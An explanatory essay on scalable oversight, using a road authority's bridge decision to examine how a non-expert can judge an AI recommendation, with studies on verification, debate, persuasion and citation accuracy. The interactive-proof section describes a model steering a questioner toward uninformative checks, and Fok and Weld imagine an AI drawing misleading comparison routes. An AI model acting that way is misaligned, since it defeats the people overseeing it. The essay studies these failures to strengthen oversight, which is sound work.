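# Verifiable justifications: what an AI system must show so that a less capable person can still rule on its case

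## How someone can rule on a question they could not answer

A verifiable justification is the material an AI system presents with an answer so that a person can decide whether to accept it, even if that person could never have found the answer alone. The problem is older than computers. Juries rule on forensic evidence, for example, and ministers rule on the advice of epidemiologists. AI makes the problem more common because organisations can run several systems of different strength in sequence and leave whatever the systems do not settle to a person. AI safety researchers study it as part of "scalable oversight", the study of how people can supervise systems whose work they cannot fully assess.

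### From the cheap model to the official

A regional road authority might manage several hundred bridges. A cheap model processes every inspection report and closes the routine files. If a report and the sensor readings disagree, the file goes to a more expensive model, which reruns the load calculations. That model cannot resolve one file, so it goes to the strongest model the authority can afford. This model writes a recommendation to keep the bridge open, bar vehicles above 7.5 tonnes, and strengthen two girders before winter. The recommendation includes the claim that no safer option exists within the budget. The authority's rules forbid any model to decide such a matter, so an official with no engineering training must approve or refuse the recommendation.

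This is an *escalated case*, a decision that goes up to a person because the systems below could not settle it or had no authority to. The official is the *human judge*, and whatever the model presents with its answer is the *justification*.

The person ruling is short of time as well as knowledge. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models an economy in which the cost of having a machine do a task keeps falling, while the cost of checking the result stays tied to human hours. Some tasks then become cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, and firms have a private incentive to use the output unchecked. The model is theoretical, and the paper does not measure how many tasks fall into this group. It does note that the first popular AI products were mostly ones whose output a person can judge in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code. A bridge recommendation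 cannot be judged that quickly.

The official also cannot judge the file by how thorough it looks. A careful forty-page engineering report used to be a sign that someone competent had spent weeks on it. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, describes the same change in scientific publishing. The effort of producing a plausible paper once worked as a rough filter, and AI has removed much of that effort without making papers comparably easier to check. To check the bridge file in the way Ma describes, the official has to find the central claims and the evidence for each, identify unstated assumptions, and decide whether the evidence supports the claims. A reader who doesn't know the subject will struggle most with the unstated assumptions.

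### Certificates

The plain way to find the two factors of 8,633 is to divide it by each prime number in turn, starting with 2. The first to leave no remainder is 89, on the twenty-fourth attempt. Someone who is given the answer "89 and 97" can confirm it with a single multiplication. This is an example of the *verification-generation asymmetry*, which means that checking an answer is often, but not always, easier than producing it. The gap widens quickly as the numbers get larger. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the case of two 1,000-digit primes multiplied together, where recovering the factors is practically impossible but checking them takes a split second.

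The pair 89 and 97 is a *certificate* for the claim that 8,633 is not prime, which means it is evidence that makes the claim's truth easy to check. The person checking doesn't have to trust whoever supplied it or know how they found it. A false claim has no certificate. Someone who insists that 8,641 is not prime cannot produce such a pair, however cleverly they argue, because 8,641 is prime.

Parts of the bridge file have something close to a certificate. The model can cite the page where the inspector recorded a 40-millimetre crack in the third girder, and the official can check a claim that the repairs fit the budget by adding up the quotations.

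People can also check an answer by recognising it. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) separates three gaps between producing an answer and checking it, which the literature tends to conflate. The first is computational, as with factors. The second is factual, as when it is easier to confirm that Paris is the capital of France than to recall it. The third is aesthetic, as when a reader sees that a page is brilliant but could not have written it. Only the computational gap helps the official with an engineering question, because she doesn't know enough about girders to recognise a right answer. Recognition is also less dependable than arithmetic, which matters if the authority uses the AI systems lower in the chain as checkers. Davidson and colleagues trained open models on invented facts, then trained them further on altered versions. The models gave the new answer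 when asked to produce one, but confirmed both the new answer and the old when asked to verify them.

### "No safer option exists"

The last claim in the recommendation differs from the others because it covers every alternative to the recommended package. Suppose engineers have identified twelve possible repairs to the bridge, each of which the authority can carry out or leave, giving 2¹², or 4,096, packages. A critic can refute the model's claim by showing one affordable package that is safer, but anyone confirming it by inspection has to compare the recommended package with the 4,095 others. With thirty possible repairs there are more than a billion packages, and no list of repairs includes the options that nobody thought of, such as a temporary bridge fifty metres upstream.

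In computer science, NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly (in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size). In co-NP, every "no" has such a certificate. "Is there a safer package?" resembles a problem in NP, and the model's claim is that the answer is no. Claims that a plan contains no hidden flaw, or that a drug has no serious side effect, have the same form.

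A claim about all possibilities sometimes has a short certificate. A number such as 8,641 is prime if no whole number between 1 and itself divides it, and every prime has a short proof that it is prime, built from the factors of the number one below it. The engineering counterpart would be a bound showing that no package within the budget could raise the bridge's capacity above a certain figure, together with a calculation showing that the recommended package reaches that figure. Such bounds exist for well-understood problems with a fixed list of options. Nobody has one for "safer" in the ordinary sense, which covers ice, overloaded lorries and how contractors behave.

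Reviewers also find it harder to notice what is missing than what is wrong. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted errors in answer keys and had language models review them. The models caught wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones. After subtracting the false alarms they raised on flawless keys, the detection rates were about 0.30 for wrongly included items and 0.09 for missing ones, and the uncertainty range for the second figure includes zero. These reviewers were models, so the ratio may be different for people, but the cause would still apply to the official. She can challenge an item on the page, but to notice that one is missing she has to think of it herself, and she cannot think of safer designs.

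### How general is the asymmetry?

Alignment researcher Paul Christiano writes in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that in research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". His hopes for delegating safety work to AI rest partly on this claim. He appeals to practical experience but, as with most of the claims he lists there, does not give a worked argument.

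In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) proposes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He calls a task verifiable if everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of the check closely tracks real quality, and solutions can be ranked. His evidence is that AI has so far solved most of the benchmarks that researchers proposed. But he notes that a benchmark that failed most of these conditions would struggle to become popular, so this success is weak evidence about tasks that don't meet them.

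Wei does not claim that the asymmetry holds everywhere. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do, and a diet such as "eat only bison and broccoli" takes a second to propose but years to test. He says any layperson can quickly verify that a site like Instagram works, but this example is weaker than he suggests. A layperson can see that the pictures load but not whether the site stores passwords safely, which is also part of "working". His most useful observation for the road authority is that preparation can improve the asymmetry. Marking a programming exercise by reading the code is tedious, but it becomes trivial once somebody has written a good set of test cases. An authority could likewise agree on load tests and permitted stresses before it considers any particular bridge.

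John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, denies that the asymmetry is general. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he observes that the intuition comes from problems in NP, which are by definition those with easily checked solutions. This supports only what he calls a rather less impressive claim, that checking is easier than solving among problems where checking is easy. His counterexample is the halting problem. Anyone can write a program that halts, or eventually stops, but no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it halts.

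Commenters on Wentworth's post identify a weakness in the example. The judge receives a program with no argument for why it halts, and has to rule on every program. An actual customer can ask for a program they can see will halt, and return any that is too obscure. Another commenter's example shows that the difficulty of checking depends heavily on what the supplier provides. Someone can make a number with exactly two prime factors by multiplying two primes. Checking the number without those factors requires factoring it, but the person who made it already has them and can include them.

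This suggests that the official should refuse any recommendation that comes without a justification she can check. Some correct recommendations have no short justification, and she will refuse those too, a drawback that the replies leave out.

One commenter showed that, if the parties may choose any valid form of proof, checking can never be harder than finding, because the checker can always ignore the proof and run the finder's method. The argument is sound for two parties with equal powers, but it doesn't help the official, who cannot run the strongest model's method.

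Wentworth's better argument concerns opponents who hide flaws. He says reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error. If a missed error carried a death sentence, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. The reply was that a person hiding a flaw can concentrate on one spot while the defender has to watch everywhere, but loses this advantage once somebody points to the spot. A security hole that takes months to find may take minutes to confirm, if necessary by breaking in. The alignment researcher Jan Leike makes the same case in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. He says he would have trouble finding the bugs in a large body of code, but much less trouble judging whether a bug that a second model reports is real.

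That deals with the flaws a critic reports, but another participant in the thread objected that it does not cover the point when the critic reports nothing more. A critic can give a certificate for a flaw but not for the absence of further flaws, so how much its silence proves depends on how skilled and honest it is.

The two sides also disagreed on whether some flaws are so hard to recognise that people miss them even when shown. Wentworth's opponent had looked at entries to a contest for innocent-looking malicious code and found that laypeople could quickly follow the trick once it was explained, though this is only one reader's impression. Wentworth replied that nobody could collect unrecognisable flaws, so their absence from a collection is weak evidence. That is true, but the opponent had a stronger answer. Some flaws take longer to confirm than others, so one can look for those that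 take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours. If there were a large hidden class of unrecognisable flaws, people should also be finding flaws that take a hundred hours to confirm.

A different objection concerns questions that nobody can state precisely. Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, argues that most goods in his house are bad in ways he would have paid to avoid, had he known what to look at when he bought them. In the discussion below the post, he adds the example of choosing the best refrigerator by his own long-term values. He could not write down a test for this, and he could not judge a purported proof either, because he would not know whether its assumptions about his values were right. Commenters replied that a buyer still does far better by shopping than by building a refrigerator, which is all it takes for checking to be easier than doing, and that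 choosing one is not a computational problem at all. Both replies are fair, but neither helps a person who has to say yes or no, because checking can be easier than doing the work and still be too hard for her.

However, the official may be a better source on unstated values than the model. A 7.5-tonne limit, for example, keeps most fire engines off the bridge. She can judge whether the town should accept this effect even if she knows no engineering, provided the justification mentions it.

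So the asymmetry is common and valuable, but it does not always hold. It is also likely to be less common in escalated cases than in research at large. If a recommendation had a quick and decisive check, one of the cheaper models could have run it and, where the rules allowed, closed the file. The files that reach the official are therefore disproportionately those that had no such check.

### Counting the judge's mistakes

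A human judge can make two kinds of error, accepting a wrong answer (a *false acceptance*) or rejecting a right one (a *false rejection*). Suppose the authority's strongest model gives 1,000 recommendations and 90% of them are right. The official reviews them and rejects half of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations | 855 | 45 | 900 |
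| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 905 | 95 | 1,000 |

Among the 905 recommendations that go ahead, 50 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 10% to about 5.5%. The review still lets through half of the wrong answers. Both figures describe "how often wrong answers get through", so a study has to state which one it reports. Of the 95 rejected recommendations, 45 were correct.

She ruled correctly 90.5% of the time, accepting 855 right answers and rejecting 50 wrong ones. The *deferral baseline*, the accuracy a judge would reach by accepting every AI answer unread, is 90% here, so her review beats it by half a percentage point.

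In general, if the AI is right with probability *p*, and the judge catches a share *c* of its wrong answers and rejects a share *r* of its right ones, she beats the baseline only when

(1 − *p*) × *c* > *p* × *r*.

The condition is harder to meet as the AI improves. With a model that is right 99% of the time, the same review yields correct rulings in only about 94.6% of cases, compared with 99% if she simply deferred to the model. To break even while catching half of the errors, she could wrongly reject at most about one right answer in 200. Davidson and colleagues build the same correction into their measure of AI verifiers. Where 10% of the candidate answers are wrong, they count a verifier as useful only if its accuracy exceeds 90%, since labeling every answer correct would already achieve 90%.

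Many experiments compare the assisted judge with the same person working alone, which can mislead. Suppose the model is right on 90% of bridge files, while the official rules correctly on 60% alone and on 80% with the model's justification in front of her. The justification raises her accuracy by 20 points, but she would do better still by accepting every answer the model gave. Feng and Liu (2026), in *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, summarise experiments by Bansal and colleagues showing that human-AI teams do not always outperform the better of their two members. For a team to do so, the person has to judge accurately when to rely on the AI and when to overrule it.

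None of this makes deferral a good policy. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but a collapsed bridge is worse than a needless second survey. With the 99% model, the official's review lowers her accuracy but cuts wrong approvals from ten to five per thousand. The review is worthwhile once a wrong approval is about ten times as bad as a wrong rejection. The 99% and 90% figures are also averages over past cases in which someone eventually learned the truth. Escalated cases are harder than average, and the model may be less accurate on them by an unknown amount. A judge who always defers also accepts every wrong answer, including any that a faulty or manipulated model states with full confidence.

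### Two experimental set-ups

To measure these errors, researchers need cases with known answers and a judge who lacks the knowledge to find those answers. Studies repeatedly use two setups for this.

In *consultancy*, one AI argues for one answer, which may be right or wrong, and the judge questions the AI before ruling. The experimenters usually assign the answer, so they can measure how often a capable AI persuades the judge of a wrong one.

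In *debate*, two AIs argue for opposing answers before a judge, and each can attack the other's claims. If false claims are harder to defend against an able opponent than true ones, the judge should be able to rule correctly on a question she could not answer herself.

The deferral baseline, which is the score a judge would get by always agreeing with the AI, needs care in both consultancy and debate. If the experimenters assign the consultant the right answer in half of the runs, this judge scores 50%, however capable the model is. In a debate the AIs contradict each other, so the judge can't agree with both. What matters to the road authority is then how the judge's accuracy compares with that of the same model when asked directly.

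## One AI advisor that explains its answer to a non-expert

The official at the road authority has one model's recommendation, its explanation, and the chance to ask it questions. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tested a similar arrangement, in which non-experts answered hard questions by chatting with an unreliable model. That model got little more than half of the exam questions right when asked directly, so the results don't describe people working with current systems. Researchers still disagree about what produced the results, and explaining them matters more as models improve.

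Researchers call the design "sandwiching". They choose a task at which the model does better than typical non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts then work with the model without expert help. At the end, the researchers count the mistakes using expert judgments or an answer key.

Bowman and colleagues assigned five people to each of two sets of multiple-choice questions. One set came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions from secondary-school to professional level. The other came from QuALITY, which tests comprehension of stories of about 5,000 words. A five-minute limit kept participants from reading the whole story. Each person answered 100 questions with the model and a different 100 without it.

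| | Exam questions | Timed stories |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model beat the deferral baseline by about ten points, even when that baseline was the model's best performance. They learned to trust its facts but not its arithmetic. Some restarted the chat to ask about each option separately, which exposed inconsistencies.

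The researchers excluded the best performer in each group, who had outscored the model without its help. This made it harder to observe cases where the model's help added nothing. Unlike the official, the remaining participants saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which ways of questioning worked. Even so, when the group's combined vote on an exam question reached the highest confidence level, it was wrong 19% of the time.

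### Answering what they knew

In *Confirmation Bias*, a paper from the AI conference AAAI, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) went back to the transcripts and suggest, less flatteringly, that participants often answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. On the exam questions, people who ended with the right answer had taken fewer conversational turns (4.5 on average) than people who ended with a wrong one (5.6). Participants did best on questions where they did not consult the model at all. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model.

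Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of four-option questions and guesses the rest, which gives her 55% alone. The model is right on 60% of the questions, including 60% of those she doesn't know. If she answers what she knows and copies the model otherwise, she scores 76%. That is 16 points more than the model, even though she detects none of its errors on questions she couldn't answer herself. The gain shrinks as the model improves, and it disappears once the model correctly answers everything she knows. The official has no knowledge of her own about the strength of girders, so this strategy would not make her more accurate than the model.

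The transcripts don't prove that people worked this way, because harder questions would also produce longer conversations and more mistakes. The strategy also can't explain the gain on the stories, because participants had no time to read them and so couldn't already know the answers. Recchia and colleagues found no link between the number of turns and accuracy on the story questions. The gain more likely came from participants being able to ask the model for a relevant passage and then find it in the text, which is how they described working.

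### Twenty minutes of research

Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments of their own. In the preliminary one, 192 people discussed difficult two-option questions with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. Half of them also saw arguments that the model had written for each option. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who only chatted with it scored 69%, significantly worse than the model alone. Those who also saw the arguments scored 73%, not significantly different from the model.

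In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each received 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They first estimated how likely each option was. They then read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that its answers were usually but not always right. Half also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. Everyone then spent about 20 minutes researching online, without using AI, and gave a final probability.

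GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. Participants scored 74% without the research questions and 73% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. After roughly 16 hours of research each, they did no better than if they had always accepted GPT-4's answer.

Their confidence in GPT-4's answer also rose after the research, even when the answer was wrong, though it rose more when the answer was right. They often explained that they had found nothing to contradict the answer.

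An empty search, one that finds no mistake, is stronger evidence that an answer is right when the search was more likely to expose a mistake. Suppose 75% of answers are right. If a search exposes 80% of wrong answers, an empty search should raise confidence from 75% to about 94%. If it exposes only 10% of them, confidence should rise only to about 77%. In both cases, a person who judged her searches correctly would lose confidence in wrong answers on average, because the searches that exposed a mistake would pull the average down. The participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose, so they either gave empty searches too much weight or misread what they found. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes.

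The research questions might have helped if they had been better. Experts judged only 39% of them likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer, and 55% of those that GPT-4 marked as high priority. The experiment included only 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other subjects or to newer models.

### Explanations a person can check

Earlier research found that an explanation can make people trust an AI without helping them judge it. Bansal and colleagues (2021) studied people who worked with an AI that gave reasons for its answers. Later papers summarise the results differently, though neither of the two discussed here credits the explanations with improving accuracy. Bowman and colleagues report that the explanations generally led people to trust the AI too much and made the team less accurate. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*,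 report that the teams were more accurate than either the person or the AI alone, but that this was also true when the AI gave only its answer and a confidence score.

Bansal and colleagues also found that teams did worse when people saw the AI's answer and reasons before trying the question themselves. An authority could therefore require the official to write down her own view first. This would help with the question of fire engines, where she has a view, but much less with the girders.

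Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Their main example is an AI's answer that a maze has a route to the exit. If the AI also draws the route, the drawing works as a certificate, because anyone can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall.

Highlighting a passage can be enough to justify an answer to one question but not another. If an AI highlights "born in Ulm" in a trusted biography of Einstein, the reader can confirm his birthplace. But if it calls a film review positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, that passage isn't enough to confirm the answer, because the review may go on to call the film terrible.

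To support the claim, Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from published experiments. On 21 of them, the person and AI together did not outperform the better of the two working alone. On another three they did, but they also did so without the explanation. The remaining five are the successes, and the only tasks on which Fok and Weld judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. The match is striking, but they made these judgements after the results were published. One of the five is the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, and the reanalysis casts doubt on half of it.

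A checkable answer can help even when the AI is usually wrong. Fok and Weld imagine someone who classifies images with 80% accuracy. Her AI assistant is right only 10% of the time, but she can always recognise when it is right. She accepts those answers and classifies the other images herself, which raises her accuracy to 82%.

Their account is weaker on claims about the best option. They imagine a maze with three exits and ask which exit has the shortest route. They predict that drawing a route to the recommended exit would not help people much, but that drawing the shortest route to each of the three would. With the second drawing, a reader can measure the three routes but must still trust that each is the shortest to its exit. A dishonest AI could draw detours to the two exits it did not recommend. The bridge model could mislead the official in the same way by comparing its package with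 poor alternatives.

The main experiment by Recchia and colleagues partly tests the claim with a language model. The research questions were meant to make GPT-4's answers easier to verify, but accuracy did not improve. Most of the questions pointed in unhelpful directions, so this result fits the claim but does little to confirm it.

### Persuasion without checking

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how much a one-sided case can change people's views. In four experiments with 6,923 participants, an AI or a human expert tried to persuade people in text conversations. Three of the experiments concerned British policy questions. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the change with that of people who had chatted about something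 unrelated.

The strongest human group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had chosen the topics and researched them in advance. They moved people by 8.3 points, 4.6 points less than the AI did. Coaching from a tool built around that AI did not significantly improve their results. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

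The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it wrote. It wrote almost 300 words per message with hardly any delay, while the debaters wrote about 54 and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims closely predicted how far people's views moved, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether participants felt lied to. Inaccurate claims also left participants feeling they had learned a lot, just as accurate ones did.

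None of this gives a false acceptance rate, because policy positions have no answer key and the researchers asked participants for their opinion, not for a correct ruling. They also instructed the AI to argue for a given position, whereas the road authority wants its model to recommend whatever is right. The effect on opinions faded from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, but the official may sign an approval the same day, before the effect has faded.

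The study gives her less reason to trust her sense that she has learned something or that she would notice a falsehood. She also hears no opponent who could point out the bad claims. Requiring the model to be brief would leave her fewer claims to check, but it would not make her safe from persuasion, since the slowed-down AI was still as persuasive as the coached debaters.

### Questions that count as evidence

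The official can also question the model. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when this questioning justifies accepting the model's answer. In computer science, an interactive proof is a procedure in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that may be lying, and accepts a false claim only rarely. Zhang and colleagues replace the classical verifier, which carries out every check perfectly, with a person who makes mistakes.

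In their example, a conference organiser checks a model's claim that a schedule has no clashes. Before the conversation starts, she lists every requirement the schedule has to meet, such as that no speaker is in two rooms at once. She then draws requirements at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. If the schedule has a clash, each draw has some chance of picking a requirement that the clash violates, regardless of the model's answers. If she asks the model to explain a session's theme, the answer may help her understand the schedule, but it doesn't count as evidence.

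For her questions to catch a false claim reliably, several conditions must hold:

- The claim is definitely true or false, and neither it nor the records change during the review.
- When she carries out a check correctly, a false claim passes with probability at most *q*, however the model answers.
- She carries out each check correctly with probability at least *c*.
- She decides in advance how much evidence is enough, rejects the claim at the first failed check, and also rejects it if she runs out of time.

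In the worst case, every check she botches lets the false claim through. The chance that a false claim passes one check is therefore at most

1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

She multiplies these limits together as checks pass, and accepts once the product falls to the false acceptance rate she will tolerate. With *q* at one half and *c* at 90%, the limit is 55% per check, and the product after six passed checks is about 2.8%.

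Zhang and colleagues find that a review can be too long as well as too short, because each extra check is another chance to reject a right answer. If every botched check of a true claim led to rejection, a right answer would pass six checks only 53% of the time, even if the model always replied properly.

The limits on *q* and *c* have to hold after every possible conversation history, because the model's replies influence what she asks next. Suppose a false claim survives each question half of the time, whatever came before. It then survives five questions about 3% of the time. But suppose a smooth first reply leads her to spend the other four questions on session themes, where no answer could reveal a clash. A false claim that survives the first question then survives all five, so passing five questions is no stronger evidence than passing one. A model whose goal was to get its claim accepted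 would steer her toward such questions whenever it could. It could also give accurate replies in a layout that she is likely to misread. An average success rate across many people and conversations would not reveal either problem.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that she reserve a fixed share of her questions for random draws from the complete list and let the others follow the conversation. This keeps the guarantee, but it can take many checks. With 100 requirements, one possible clash and 90% reliable checking, she would need more than 300 passed checks to reduce false acceptance to 5%. On the same assumptions, checking the whole list twice would take 200 checks and miss a clash at most 1% of the time.

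Random checks save work when a single error shows up in many places. For example, if a model claims to have multiplied two large tables of numbers, a person can multiply both sides of the claim by a random column of zeros and ones and compare the results. A wrong product fails this test at least half the time, wherever the error is. The bridge file offers no similar check of the claim that no safer option exists, because nobody can write a complete list of options to sample from.

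Zhang and colleagues have not tested the scheme on people, but they report simulations in which one language model questioned another without prescribed checks. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 and accepted 15% of Sonnet's wrong initial answers and 67% of its right ones without revision. On a much harder exam, the same pair did no better than chance, with Haiku accepting 32% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones. One explanation the paper offers is that Haiku lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and challenged only those it partly understood. An official with no engineering training would probably question the bridge file in the same way.

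## Answers that quote their sources

To question a model well, the official has to know what to ask. She needs less knowledge to follow a citation, because it points to a document by somebody else, which she can open. But the source may not exist, it may not contain the quoted words, the words may not support the claim, or the source may conflict with the rest of the evidence. Each of these faults takes more time and knowledge to find than the one before.

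### One ruling, four checks

Suppose the bridge file also contains a legal claim. The model writes that the authority owes nothing to a haulage firm whose lorries would be barred from the bridge under the new weight limit, and it quotes a sentence from an appeal court ruling. The official is neither a lawyer nor an engineer.

She can check whether the ruling exists by typing its name into a public database of court decisions, and then search the text for the quoted sentence. Each check takes about a minute and requires no knowledge of law.

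To find out whether the sentence supports the claim, she has to read the ruling, which may take an hour. A careful lay reader would probably notice if the sentence came from a passage where the judges summarise an argument they go on to reject. But suppose the case was about a weekend road closure, while the weight limit will last for years. She can see the difference but doesn't know whether it matters in law.

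The ruling may also be unrepresentative of the law as a whole. A higher court may have overturned it, or most other courts may have decided the opposite. Finding out could take a lawyer a day with a specialist database. The claim that nothing important contradicts the ruling is hard to confirm for the same reason as the claim that no safer option exists.

According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, a reader who has confirmed that a medical source exists and supports the claim must still judge whether it is adequate for the decision they face. Its adequacy depends on the study's design, its age, the people it covered and the institution behind it.

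### Invented court cases

Citations to cases that don't exist are the easiest fault to find, and lawyers who file AI-written briefs have supplied many examples. In a trademark case in New York, a judge found that 14 of the 60 cases cited in one brief did not exist. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that the lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but had never checked the citations himself. The judge entered a default judgment against his client, and the court later ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

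Nobody needs legal training to find such a fault. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) reproduces a ruling in another New York case, in which the judge fined a lawyer $2,500. She claimed to have checked her citations by hand, and the judge replied that doing so would have "instantly shown" the problem. His count of her fabrications covers only the faults that are easy to find. It excludes any real case on the right topic whose holding she had completely mischaracterised, though he considered such citations grossly misleading.

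Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer, has collected about 1,600 court documents from 35 countries that contain AI-generated errors, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). In one Louisiana case, a law clerk found fabricated quotes in a first draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result unread. The judge then found seven quotes that were missing from the original rulings or misrepresented them.

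An invented case discredits the justification, but the answer may still be right. Charlotin notes that some of these lawyers win anyway, and the Louisiana judge granted part of the motion. If the official rejected every recommendation with a fake source, she would reject some that were correct. She could instead send the file back and demand a justification with real sources.

Software can run this check on a large scale. Eye on Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature* (2026) describes an AI-assisted audit in *The Lancet* of about 97 million references in biomedical papers. It found 4,046 fakes, or about one in 24,000, but the rate had grown more than twelvefold since 2023. Peer reviewers had missed all of these fakes, which a database search could reveal.

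### GopherCite

Software can also guarantee that a quote is genuine. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, an early system from the AI company DeepMind that did this. GopherCite sends a question to Google Search and passes the resulting pages to a language model. The model writes an answer, followed by the title of a page and a quote from it. While the model writes the quote, the software allows only text that appears word for word on the page.

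The researchers first showed the model a few examples and had it write tens of thousands of answers with quotes. Paid raters picked out good ones, and the researchers trained the model on about 5,000 of these. Raters also compared pairs of answers, and a second model learned from about 33,000 such comparisons to predict which answer a rater would prefer. The researchers used its scores to train the first model further. They also had the first model write up to 64 answers to a question and showed only the highest-scoring one.

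Raters judged whether each answer was "plausible", meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and "supported", meaning that the quote was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. If they needed any other information, they had to mark the answer as unsupported. The software ensured that the source existed and that the quote matched its wording, and the raters judged support from the quote and the page's title, but nobody checked whether the source was representative.

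On 115 factual questions, the best version of the system gave plausible and supported answers 80% of the time. Answers and passages that people had selected scored 83.5%. On 121 questions that called for an explanation, the best version scored 67%. When the system declined to answer the 30% of questions where its scores were lowest, the results rose to about 90% on the factual questions and 80% on the explanatory ones.

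A supported answer could still be false, as Menick and colleagues acknowledged. When they tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out popular falsehoods, raters found 59% of the answers plausible and supported, but only 22% true. For example, when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan.

The requirement to quote something contributed to this result. Hardly anyone publishes a page explaining that an energy drink doesn't make people grow wings, so GopherCite had nothing to quote for a true answer. It correctly answered that people use all of their brain, because it could quote an article debunking the myth that they use only 10%. Showing only the highest-scoring answer may have added to the problem, since the scores predicted what raters would prefer and the raters had not checked the facts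 independently.

Claims that something does not exist are also hard to support with a quote. Menick and colleagues give the example of the claim that no US president was ever an AI researcher. Supporting it would require a list of every president's occupations. They suggest letting an opponent look for counter-evidence, and later debate experiments combined an opponent with software that verifies quotes.

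### How often the source supports the claim

GopherCite is now of historical interest. Current research agents, AI systems that search the web repeatedly and write a report, may cite dozens of pages. Several audits have measured how often those pages support the claims they are cited for.

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, put 1,450 questions to each of four search engines that write answers with citations. Thirty-four people checked the answers and found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and that 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they accompanied. YouChat's score of 11% lowered the first figure, while the other three engines scored between 59% and 69%.

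YouChat also had the least accurate citations, yet people rated its answers the most helpful. Bing Chat had the most accurate citations and the lowest helpfulness rating, partly because it often copied passages that did not answer the question. Four engines are too few for a general rule, but these results give the official another reason not to rely on her impression of an answer.

Checking whether a source supports a claim can require an expert. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents SourceCheckup, a program that splits a model's medical answers into single statements and uses another model to compare each with its sources. In an earlier version, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with a panel of doctors on 88% of these comparisons. In *Generating Medical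 Errors*, an account published by Stanford HAI, the team adds that the model agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with each other. So even experts with both the claim and the source in front of them sometimes disagree about whether the source supports the claim.

A test of five models on 1,200 questions produced more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. Most of the models did poorly at providing relevant sources. Even models that could look up sources sometimes gave working links that did not support their answers.

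In a more recent audit, *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write reports on research questions. They checked separately whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the claim, using an AI judge for the last two. Checking support takes more work than the other checks. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports claim |
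|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

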